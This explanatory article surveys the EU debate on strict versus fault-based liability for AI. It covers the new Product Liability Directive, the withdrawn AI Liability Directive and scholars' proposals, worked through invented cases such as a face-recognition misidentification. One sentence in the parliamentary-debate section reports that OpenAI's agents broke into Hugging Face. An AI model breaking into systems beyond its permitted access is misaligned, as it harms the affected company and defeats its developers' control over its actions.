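# Strict or fault-based liability for AI in EU law: the academic debate

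## What is the dispute about, and which rules apply now?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone in the European Union, liability law determines who pays and what the injured person has to prove. The EU has harmonised the rules on defective products and leaves most of the rest of liability law to its member states. Since 2019, scholars and EU institutions have argued over whether these rules suit AI. They mainly disagree about whether a company should pay only when it was careless, only when its product was unsafe, or whenever its system does harm.

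Suppose a delivery robot swerves on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. One company developed the robot and its software, and a grocery chain runs it.

Under *fault-based liability*, the defendant pays only if it caused the harm intentionally or by breaching a duty of care. The pedestrian has to show a lapse, for example that the chain sent the robot out with a worn sensor or that the developer skipped a test a careful developer would have run. She also has to show that this lapse caused the swerve. If both companies took proper care and the robot swerved anyway, she gets no compensation.

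Under *defect-based liability*, the manufacturer pays if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and this caused the harm. The pedestrian need not prove that anyone was careless, but she must show that the robot fell short of the expected standard. One bad swerve may not be enough to prove this, since a passer-by might have kicked the robot. EU legislation calls defect-based liability "liability without fault". Many authors call it strict, which confuses the debate because the claim still fails without a defect.

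Under *strict liability* in the full sense, the defendant pays for harm caused by a thing or activity, even if nobody was careless and the thing was not defective. The pedestrian has to prove only that she was injured and that the robot caused the injury. The defendant is usually the operator, meaning whoever runs the system and benefits from its use, which here is the grocery chain.

The routes open to her depend on where the robot hit her. Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, contrasts France with Germany. French law has a broad rule of strict liability for things, under which whoever has custody of an object is liable for the harm it causes. The German legislature has instead imposed strict liability only in specific areas, the best known being motor vehicles, and liability for everything else depends on fault. So a pedestrian in Strasbourg can probably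 sue the chain without alleging carelessness, while one across the Rhine in Kehl must show that one of the specific strict regimes covers the robot or prove fault. An EU rule of strict liability for operators would therefore change German law a good deal but French law rather little.

Besides Wagner, three scholars and one institute have shaped the argument. Philipp Hacker, of the European University Viadrina, wrote the European Parliament's September 2024 impact assessment of the AI liability proposal. Christiane Wendehorst is a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and a former president of the European Law Institute. Andrea Bertolini, of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, has written studies on AI liability for Parliament's legal affairs committee. The European Law Institute, a Vienna-based association of academics, judges and practising lawyers, drafts model legislation and published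 its own version of a new product liability directive in 2022.

### Two proposals, one law

The legislative history starts with a 2019 report by an expert group that the Commission had set up. In October 2020 Parliament passed a resolution asking for legislation on AI liability. The Commission consulted the public from October 2021 and put forward two proposals on 28 September 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. One revised the 1985 Product Liability Directive (PLD), the EU's defect-based regime. The other, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove under national law. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists the AILD's main tools as lighter evidentiary requirements,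 court orders for evidence from AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

Parliament and the Council adopted the PLD in October 2024. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AILD and formally did so that October. Defect-based liability is therefore the only kind with a general EU-wide rule covering AI.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

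The new Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, including a robot that went on sale in spring 2026, even if it injures someone in 2028.

The biggest change for AI is that the definition of a product now includes software. The preamble to the final text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (September 2024) names AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. Information does not, so neither the content of an e-book nor bare source code can give rise to liability under the directive. Courts will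 have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information or a defect in the software. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

The pedestrian can sue the manufacturer of the robot and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the navigation software. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither exists, the company that stores and ships the goods. If she cannot find any such company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original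 manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

The list does not include operators. The grocery chain can be liable under the directive only if it also fills one of the listed roles. For example, it would be a manufacturer if it had developed the robots for its own use.

After the sale, a manufacturer that can still supply updates is liable for defects that an update introduces and for defects that persist because it failed to supply a necessary security update. It cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract or rely on a national cap. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

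The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The rules on property and data differ slightly. If the pedestrian uses her phone both privately and for work, she can recover the cost of the smashed phone but not the loss of files she also used for work.

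Under the directive, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, does not by itself give rise to a claim. Neither do invasions of privacy or discrimination. This excludes much of the harm that AI software without a physical body is likely to cause. For example, the directive does not cover an applicant who is refused a loan because a scoring system is biased, or a saver who loses money on a system's bad investment advice. They need another legal basis, in national law or in other EU legislation such as the data protection rules. If they brought a fault-based claim under national law, the AILD would have helped them prove it.

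### What stays with the member states

Within its scope, the PLD does not let member states set stricter or looser rules unless it provides for them. Outside that scope, states keep their own rules on contractual liability, fault-based liability and strict liability that does not depend on a defect. The preamble gives the example of operators' strict liability for genetically modified organisms. France can therefore keep its liability rule for things and Germany its rule for vehicles, and the directive does not appear to stop a state from making robot operators strictly liable. National law also sets the amount of compensation and decides whether it covers pain and suffering, so compensation for the same injury will differ between countries.

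The exact scope of the directive is less clear. Denmark wants to keep a regime under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. It argues that this is fault-based liability and therefore outside the directive's scope. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, treats the question as open.

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. Just under four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps without publishing one, and the firm knew of no public steps in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of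 the vote in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the act had passed and would apply from 9 December. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, so Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline.

The delay matters to anyone injured by an AI product in a member state that is late in transposing the directive. Under general EU law, a private person cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that fails, the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay. Meanwhile, the old product liability statute still applies, and it is uncertain whether software counts as a product under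 it.

Even states that implement the directive on time will not have identical rules. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three Reed Smith lawyers, point to the Finnish and Swedish drafts, which drop the requirement that a claimant's difficulties of proof be "excessive" before a court presumes a defect or causation. The directive does not expressly permit this, and the question may end up before the EU's Court of Justice.

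No court can have applied the new rules to an accident yet, because the products they govern are only about to go on sale. Case law will require an injury, a lawsuit and probably an appeal. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. The Commission's first evaluation of the rules is due in December 2030. Until there are judgments, scholars have to argue from the wording of the rules, cases under the 1985 directive and comparisons with other strict liability regimes.

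### Why the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive

In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the proposal. The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

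The record of the negotiations fits that reading. The European Parliament's progress page, *AI liability directive*, reports that more than two years after the proposal, the Council had held only preliminary discussions in a working party. Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee thought the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge, to propose rejection. Still, "no foreseeable agreement" was a forecast about talks that had hardly begun. Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing, and *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reported that some lawmakers and member states resisted the withdrawal. The Commission withdrew the proposal anyway. *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI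 Liability* (EAPIL, 2025) records that the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a different reason for the withdrawal: the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. The directive would have left 27 national laws of fault in place, but withdrawing it also leaves them in place, without a common rule on evidence. Fragmentation is a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, than for having no EU rule.

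Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026, in a Strasbourg debate on the global governance of AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for its return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. The PLD already does this when a defective product causes bodily injury. But van Sparrentak also wants a liability act to cover testing and development, where existing law covers little. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot claim under the PLD, because only natural persons can. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the system on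 the market or put it into service.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's safety legislation for AI, already gives Europe a full set of rules. But parts of the act are not in force, and Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of it. The centre-right was also somewhat divided. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the German conservative Axel Voss included liability requirements in a proposal for international inspections of AI.

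Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the PLD already cover certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had disputed that a few days earlier in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. He argued that fines under the AI Act can punish a company but do not compensate the person it harmed, who still has to prove fault and causation when the system makes its own decisions.

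## Could a person harmed by an opaque AI system have proved a claim?

The difficulty Benifei described is one of proof. In a fault-based claim for harm caused by an AI system, the claimant must prove that a person made a mistake, that the mistake affected the system's output, and that the output caused the damage.

It is usually hardest to prove that the mistake caused the output. Developers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until most of the system's answers are right, and often nobody can tell from those settings why it gave a particular answer. Even a carefully built model gets some answers wrong, so an error does not prove carelessness, and a claimant who proves carelessness has still not shown that it caused the error.

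Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, tests the Commission's two 2022 proposals on an invented case. An unknown woman robs a bank, and a camera films her face. The bank runs the footage through face recognition software made by a company called SmartView, which identifies one of the bank's customers, Ms Smith, as the robber. Her accounts freeze automatically. She misses payments, loses her home and owes penalties on her credit line. Weeks later it turns out she had nothing to do with the robbery. Only 25% of the training images showed women, and both SmartView and the bank knew this.

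Without access to the training data, Ms Smith cannot show the imbalance. Even if she could, SmartView might reply that a model trained on equal numbers of men and women would have picked her too.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Article 3 of the AILD would have let a court order the manufacturer or operator of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant documents and data, which addressed the lack of access. Ms Smith would first have had to ask SmartView for the evidence and be refused. She would then have had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, and the misidentification would probably have been enough. The court could have ordered only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and could have protected trade secrets, for example by restricting who saw the documents.

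If SmartView had ignored the order, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume that SmartView had breached the relevant duty of care, though SmartView could still have disproved this. A refusal before any court order would not have triggered the presumption.

Li and Schütte (2024), in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, point out that the threat of a presumed breach works only against a defendant. Suppose a patient sues a hospital over an AI-assisted diagnosis, and the software's manufacturer holds the logs. The manufacturer is not being sued, so it risks nothing under the draft by withholding them. A presumed breach is also not enough to establish fault in member states that further require the defendant to have been personally to blame.

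Li and Schütte also see a paradox in the disclosure rules, which help only people harmed by an AI system, even though those people may need disclosure to show that an AI system harmed them. This objection goes a little too far, because under Article 3 the system would only have had to be "suspected of having caused damage".

They are more convincing when they disagree with Hacker, who thought that claimants could also use Article 3 to support strict liability claims. Article 1 of the draft confined the disclosure rules to fault-based claims. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Germany could therefore not have used them in a strict liability claim against the car's keeper. To use them, she would have had to bring a fault-based claim as well.

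### What Article 4 would have presumed

Article 4 would have helped with causation, but Wagner stressed that its presumption covered only the link between the defendant's breach and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the breach, unless the court presumed it under Article 3(5), and prove that the output caused the damage.

The duty also had to be intended to prevent this kind of damage, and the breach had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output. Failure to register a system, for example, would not have counted, because registration does not change what the system does. The remaining conditions depended on the defendant and the type of system.

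| Defendant | Relevant breach | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of a high-risk system | Only listed AI Act duties: training data, transparency, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, corrective action | No presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant has reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise |
| Operator of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor or suspend the system, or feeding it irrelevant data | Same as above |
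| Manufacturer or operator of any other system | Any duty of care whose purpose is to prevent the damage | The court finds it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
| Private, non-professional user | Any such duty | The user materially interfered with the system's operation, or failed to set operating conditions despite having the duty and ability to do so |

Wagner found it odd that the draft limited the relevant duties precisely for manufacturers of the riskiest systems, and that its list of those duties left out the AI Act's duty to manage risks. The general rule, as Hacker notes, covered duties of care under any EU or national law. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, assumes that only the breach of an AI-specific duty could ever trigger the presumption, but that is true only of the manufacturers' list.

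Ms Smith's claim against SmartView succeeds at each of these steps. An expert examines the disclosed data, finds too few women in it and establishes a breach of the AI Act's rules on training data. The court presumes that this shortage led to the misidentification. She can easily show that the misidentification led to the freeze, and the freeze to her losses. But national law must also allow compensation for purely financial loss, and in Germany, for example, that usually requires more than ordinary negligence.

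SmartView's best defence is that any model could have made the same mistake. Hacker argues that courts should not accept this as a rebuttal of the presumption. Almost all machine-learning models make errors, so every developer could use the same defence, and the presumption would be worthless.

SmartView might have better evidence than the bare possibility of error. Suppose tests showed that its software wrongly matches 4 in 1,000 women, and that the same software trained on balanced data wrongly matches 3 in 1,000. If the balanced version errs only where the original does, three out of four misidentified women would have been misidentified anyway, so the chance that the imbalance harmed Ms Smith would be one in four. If balanced training instead cut the error rate to 1 in 1,000, that chance would be three in four. A court could reasonably accept the first result as rebutting the presumption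 and reject the second. Either way, Ms Smith gains from the presumption because SmartView would have to pay for the retraining and the tests.

Ms Smith would struggle to prove causation in her claim against the bank. If SmartView's instructions required an employee to check every match, and the bank let the software freeze accounts without a check, the bank is in breach. But the check would have come after the software had named her, so the bank can show that the output would have been the same. Hacker concludes that she needs a different presumption, that the missing check caused her loss.

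The Commission thought such help unnecessary. The preamble to its proposal excluded damage that follows from a human assessment of an AI system's advice, on the grounds that there is no black box between a person's decision and the harm. Ms Smith can argue that an employee comparing the two faces would have noticed the mistake, but she would have to prove it, and Hacker points out that there are no settled standards for proper oversight.

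Human involvement can also make it hard to prove that the output caused the damage. Bertolini gives the example of a car with an autonomous mode that leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle. A component may have failed, or the driver may have switched the autonomous mode off or ignored a warning to take over. If the court treats the whole car as the AI system, the collision is enough to prove the link, and liability comes close to being strict. If the court treats only the driving software as the AI system, the victim must first reconstruct the accident. Bertolini calls this circular, because the presumption was meant to spare the victim that work. The criticism matters where people and software share a task, but less so for Ms Smith, whose accounts froze without human involvement.

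### The parallel rules that became law

The PLD has similar rules in Articles 9 and 10, which were Articles 8 and 9 of the 2022 draft. They apply to all products, so a claimant can demand evidence about an AI system that is not high-risk. She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
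- the claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety rules that protect against this kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

Hacker thinks Ms Smith would do well under these rules, because naming the wrong person is as obvious a malfunction as the draft preamble's example of an exploding bottle. But the PLD does not cover her purely financial losses, a restriction Hacker criticises.

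Suppose instead that the software mistakes her for the robber when she enters the bank, and a security door shuts on her hand. She can use the PLD because she has a bodily injury. If the court accepts that the misidentification was an obvious malfunction, she may not need the training data. The court's acceptance is less certain than it would be for an exploding bottle, because people do not expect any bottle to explode but may expect face recognition to make occasional mistakes.

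The PLD has a fallback for cases in which the malfunction is not obvious, which Wagner wanted to delete. Under draft Article 9(4), it applied when technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. If the claimant showed that the product had "contributed" to the damage, and that it was likely defective or that a defect was a likely cause of the damage, the court had to presume the defect, causation or both.

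Wagner could not see what "contributed" meant other than "caused", which would leave no causation to presume. But a product can cause damage without its defect being the reason, so the link between the defect and the damage would still be left to presume. The final version, Article 10(4), drops the word. It also drops the defendant's separate right to contest the conditions, a right Wagner had called superfluous.

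The final wording does not resolve Wagner's other objections. Wagner read the provision as lowering the standard of proof to "more likely than not" and wanted the legislature to say so openly. Article 10(4) is still a presumption and does not define "likely". The preamble explains, however, that the usual national standard, often a high degree of probability, would be too difficult for claimants to meet in these cases.

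Wagner also thought the fallback unnecessary, because a court would have little reason to think a defect likely if the product had not malfunctioned or broken a safety rule and the manufacturer had disclosed everything. Opaque AI systems may be an exception. A court may learn nothing from a neural network's settings, while a series of similar accidents suggests a defect without proving it to the usual standard. The final text covers this situation, since the fallback applies "despite the disclosure of evidence".

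Bertolini objects that the fallback is unpredictable. The directive does not define "excessive difficulty" or "likelihood", so one judge might hold a manufacturer liable even though the claimant has fully proved only the damage, while another might dismiss a claim on the same facts. Manufacturers could face something close to strict liability in some courts without being able to plan or insure for it.

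### Would claimants be able to use these rules?

Wagner considered the disclosure rules in both proposals well balanced. The claimant has to present a plausible case, and the loser of a European lawsuit usually pays the winner's costs. Wagner therefore saw little risk of the kind of abuse associated with American discovery, in which the parties can demand extensive evidence from each other before trial. But the risk of paying the other side's costs also deters people with good claims but uncertain evidence.

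Hacker worries that the plausibility threshold is too high and compares it with a rule in EU discrimination law, under which the burden of proof shifts to the defendant once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Many claimants cannot gather even those facts, and the rule has had limited success. Hacker would require disclosure once the claimant shows damage and the involvement of an AI system, unless the claimant competes with the defendant.

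The comparison fits some systems better than others. Ms Smith knows that the software was wrong because she did not rob the bank. A rejected loan applicant is in a weaker position because nobody can look up a "true" credit score to compare with the system's. Hacker therefore expects the presumption based on an obvious malfunction to work for systems that classify things, such as face recognition, but much less well for systems that produce scores.

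Even after disclosure, most claimants, lawyers and judges will need an expert to interpret the AI Act's documentation, which is written for engineers and regulators. The claimant must pay that expert before she knows whether the documents contain anything useful. As Hacker observes, a defendant also has an incentive to hand over vast amounts of inconclusive data, because doing so avoids the presumption and raises the claimant's costs.

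The final PLD partly responds to this problem by letting courts require the parties to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. But someone still has to pay the expert, and if the damages are only a few thousand euros, even a strong claim may not justify the expense. Hacker calls for better access to litigation funding.

Bertolini therefore expects many claimants to turn to other national rules. Under the 1985 directive, claimants chose national contract or tort law in 20% of the cases where the directive could have applied. This is weak evidence that the directive failed, since it suggests that most claimants did use it. The small number of lawsuits, which Bertolini also cites, is stronger evidence, although settlements could explain part of it. Advocate Magazine's *Products liability in the European Union* (2025) is similarly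 sceptical, saying that the directive's promise to spare claimants from proving fault "has rarely worked".

In *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, Wagner (2024) saw no urgent case for the AILD with the PLD in place. Wagner considered it necessary only for purely financial interests and for personality rights, which protect such things as privacy and dignity. This is convincing for bodily injury claims against manufacturers, because the PLD offers at least as much help with proof as the AILD.

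But the remaining cases include Ms Smith's original one and those of people whom a scoring system wrongly denies a loan or a job. Hacker notes that many of the systems the AI Act classifies as high-risk mainly cause this kind of harm.

### The delay of the AI Act

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest, about a year after the new PLD starts to apply. A court cannot presume that a product is defective because it fell short of a safety rule that did not yet bind the manufacturer. If the face recognition software went on sale in early 2027, Ms Smith could not use the AI Act's standards for training data to trigger the presumption.

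The delay may also leave claimants with less evidence. The postponed duties include automatic record-keeping, and a court can order defendants to disclose only evidence they have. Hacker proposed extending disclosure to records that defendants were legally required to keep, but this does not help until the record-keeping duty applies. The gap will outlast the delay for some systems, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

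The PLD's other presumptions do not depend on the AI Act, and manufacturers must still follow other safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. Bertolini expected the presumption based on safety rules to matter little anyway, because manufacturers rarely market products that fail mandatory requirements.

The delay would have weakened the AILD more, because its presumption of causation against manufacturers of high-risk systems applied only if they had breached one of the listed AI Act duties. Until those duties applied, Ms Smith would have had to prove that the shortage of women in SmartView's training data led the software to pick her.

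## Is product liability really strict, and should a defect be required?

The Commission presented the AILD as fault-based liability and the PLD as liability without fault. Wagner and Hacker both argue that the two amount to the same thing in most AI cases.

### When a defect is a breach of duty

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint, a design defect if the blueprint is unsafe, and a warning defect if the instructions are wrong or omit a danger. An AI system could have a manufacturing defect if a download broke off and left part of the model missing from one device. But copies of a program are normally identical, so they share the same errors. Hacker therefore expects most AI cases to be about design defects.

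Hacker calls the strictness of the PLD "a fiction". Wagner points out that a court cannot use a survey to find out how much safety people are entitled to expect, because most people expect products to be safe and have never considered what extra safety would cost. The court has to ask whether an alternative design would have prevented more harm than it cost. Germany's highest civil court used this risk-utility test in a 2009 case about airbags. A manufacturer that fails the test has chosen a design that a careful manufacturer would have rejected, which is also what a claimant has to show in a fault-based claim.

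Hacker acknowledges that the argument does not apply to manufacturing defects. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack, the manufacturer is liable even if no precaution could have prevented it.

The comparison with fault is also weaker when the defendant did not design the product. An importer is liable for a bad design it had no part in, and a manufacturer is liable for a defective component even if it chose the supplier carefully. In these cases somebody may have breached a duty, but the company that pays did not. Wendehorst's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* therefore seems more accurate in treating "defect liability" as separate from both fault-based and strict liability. One defence still brings defect liability closer to fault, because a manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.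 The final PLD keeps this defence but lets member states exclude it under certain conditions.

If claimants have to prove much the same thing under both regimes, they need the same help proving it. Hacker concluded that the EU should replace the two proposals with a single regulation.

### How safe does an AI system have to be?

Suppose an AI diagnostic tool misses two of every 1,000 patients with a certain tumour. Doctors working without it miss five, and the best rival system misses one. Whether the two missed patients can claim against the tool's manufacturer depends on the benchmark the tool is judged against.

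| Benchmark | Is the tool defective? | Result for the two patients |
|---|---|---|
| The average doctor | No, it misses fewer tumours | Neither gets compensation |
| The best system | Yes, the rival misses fewer | Both can claim, but the rival might have missed one of them too |
| None (strict liability) | It makes no difference | Both get compensation if the missed diagnosis harmed them |

Some authors apply the human benchmark to the individual mistake. On their view, a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour is defective if an average doctor would have spotted it, even if doctors miss more tumours overall. Hacker tests this approach on a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot mistook a truck crossing the road for a distant bridge. An alert driver would not have made that mistake, but a system that occasionally makes it might still cause 90% fewer accidents than human drivers.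 If the manufacturer had to pay for every such error, it might not sell the system at all. Hacker would therefore judge the system by its overall error rate.

Comparing that rate with the average human's is not enough either. Once the diagnostic tool performs better than doctors, its manufacturer would have no legal incentive to improve it. Conversely, a tool that performs worse than a doctor may be worth having where patients would otherwise get no diagnosis.

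Judging every AI system against the best one on the market would leave only the market leader safe from claims, which Hacker thinks would harm competition. The PLD rules out this benchmark, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. But a claimant can still use the better product as evidence that a safer design was possible.

Hacker would start with technical standards, where they exist. Without a standard, the court would presume that a system that performs worse than humans is defective. To rebut this presumption, the manufacturer would have to show, for example in a randomised trial, that patients are better off with the system than without it, and that no reasonable alternative design was available. A system that outperforms humans would also be defective if a reasonable alternative design had been available. In both cases, the manufacturer would have to warn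 users of the errors that remain.

Suppose 100,000 patients with the tumour rely on the invented tool, and it misses the tumour in 200 of them. A redesign that matched the rival would prevent 100 of these misses. If each miss causes €50,000 of harm, the redesign would prevent €5 million of harm. Under the risk-utility test, the tool is defective if the redesign would have cost €3 million, but not if it would have cost €8 million. In the second case, all 200 patients go without compensation, although the manufacturer could predict their number almost exactly.

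Strict liability avoids this calculation but still requires a comparison. Because the tumour made the patients ill, a court can find that the tool harmed them only by comparing their treatment with what would have followed a better diagnosis. The court then has to decide whether a better diagnosis means an average doctor's or a perfect one. The definition of harm in Hacker's own proposal assumes a perfect prediction.

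### A scheme with several levels of liability

Hacker would drop the defect requirement for some AI systems and keep it for others:

- Strict liability would apply to manufacturers and professional operators of high-risk systems that should harm nobody when they work properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. It would also apply to anyone who develops or uses a system that the AI Act prohibits.
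- Rebuttable presumptions of defect or fault, and of causation, would apply to high-risk systems that disadvantage some people even when they work properly, such as credit scoring and recruitment software. They would also apply to all AI that is not high-risk, and to small firms during a product's first three years on the market.
- Consumers who use AI would be liable only for fault, with limited help for the claimant on causation.

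The reason for treating credit scoring and recruitment differently is that even a correct decision can leave an applicant worse off. Under strict liability, a company would have to compensate an unqualified applicant whom its software correctly rejected. A presumption lets the company defend the decision, for example by disclosing its training data and how the system treats different groups.

The dividing line is less clear than these examples suggest. Hacker proposes that a system belongs with credit scoring if more than, say, 20% of its outputs would cause damage even if every prediction were perfect. (The paper applies this test to the other group, evidently by mistake.) The result can depend on what a court counts as an output, as with the face recognition software that shut a security door on Ms Smith's hand. If every face it checks is an output, a perfect system would harm almost nobody,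 because few people who enter a bank are robbers, and SmartView would be strictly liable. If only the matches count, a perfect system would disadvantage everyone it identifies, and SmartView would face only a presumption. Hacker puts some uses of face recognition, including those that lead to a justified arrest, in the credit-scoring group.

The exception for small firms is hard to justify from the victim's point of view. A patient does not choose a diagnostic tool by the size of its manufacturer, yet she could not rely on strict liability if a start-up had made it. Injured patients would bear part of the cost of what Hacker presents as a subsidy for innovation.

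A separate rule applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If a model were part of 1,000 applications and only one was high-risk, strict liability would cover only that one. The injured person could claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the company operating the application. The two companies would agree between themselves who is responsible for what, and the one that paid could recover the money from the other if the other was at fault.

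Hacker proposes safe harbours to give developers more certainty. These are numerical thresholds above which the law would presume that a system meets a requirement. A recruitment tool might count as accurate enough if it gets more than 80% of its decisions right and scores above 0.8 on a second measure, which falls when the tool overlooks suitable candidates or selects unsuitable ones. The law would presume a breach below some lower threshold. But a tool could pass both tests overall and still be much less reliable for women than for men, so it would need separate thresholds for each group.

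The last part of the scheme is an EU-wide fund for people injured by defects that nobody could have discovered. It would pay those whose claims fail only because the manufacturer can use this as a defence. Hacker argues that the fund would not make manufacturers less careful, because they cannot prevent defects that nobody can detect. This holds for precautions against known dangers, but a fund that covers the damage gives manufacturers less reason to pay for research into unknown ones.

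In his September 2024 study for Parliament's research service, Hacker found that the Commission had examined too few policy options and cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. The study again discussed a mix of strict and fault-based liability, but it also proposed extending the AILD to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and eventually replacing it with a regulation on liability for software in general. Courts would then no longer have to decide whether a program counts as AI.

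### Is AI dangerous enough to need its own rule?

Wagner would keep the defect requirement, arguing that AI is unlikely to cause more harm than the human control it replaces and may prevent a significant number of accidents in many sectors. If the requirement were dropped only for AI, someone injured by a robotic lawnmower could claim without proving a defect, but a neighbour injured by an ordinary lawnmower would still have to prove one. Wagner sees no good reason for that difference and does not think it viable to drop the requirement for all products.

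A lower accident rate does not determine who should pay for the accidents that still happen. The hypothetical diagnostic tool reduces missed tumours from five to two per 1,000 patients, but those two patients are just as ill. However, strict liability could place the heavier liability on the safer method. If one in five of the doctors' misses is careless, the doctors would be liable to one patient per 1,000, while a strictly liable manufacturer would have to pay two. Hospitals might then stay with the more dangerous method. Wendehorst also warns that strict liability for AI-driven devices could be inconsistent with the rules for human-driven ones.

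Wagner's conclusion depends on the state of the technology in 2023, and Wagner would reconsider it for a world dominated by AI. AI has become far more capable since then, but the argument depends more on accident rates than on capability.

The objection about splitting the law is weaker against a rule based on danger, since national laws already treat cars and aircraft differently from bicycles. Wendehorst takes this approach, under which strict liability is justified if something causes frequent or serious harm even when nobody is careless and nothing is defective, or if proof is so difficult that many victims would go uncompensated. The AI Act's high-risk list does not suit this rule, because it also includes products that are safe unless they are clearly defective. Wendehorst would make the operator of a large cleaning robot in a public space strictly liable, but not the operator of a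 small robot vacuum cleaner or a toy.

For product liability, Wendehorst proposes that victims should only have to prove that the harm came from an incident that might have something specifically to do with the AI, not that the AI was defective. A cleaning robot that suddenly moves towards a passer-by meets this condition, but a switched-off robot that someone trips over does not. This rule would help the patients with the missed tumours more than the PLD's presumption for obvious malfunctions would. A miss plainly has to do with the AI, but a court might see it as an expected error rather than an obvious malfunction.

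Wendehorst (2022) wrote *AI liability in Europe*, an explainer for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, shortly before the Commission published its proposals. It set out three policy options for accidents, the most far-reaching of which was strict liability, compulsory insurance or both. Most European countries already have strict liability for cars, aircraft and railways, so the devices not yet covered are mainly lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones. Wendehorst asked whether it might be simpler to extend the existing laws to these devices.

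Another option was to make defects easier to prove, which the PLD has since done. Wendehorst wondered how much difference this would make, since a judge might well infer a defect anyway when a robot knocks someone over.

The remaining option was to make operators prove that they had taken proper care. This would give businesses a strong reason to follow the AI Act and document that they had done so. But it could be harsh on a consumer who cannot prove that she installed every update for her lawnmower, and it would not help the victim of an operator who had taken proper care.

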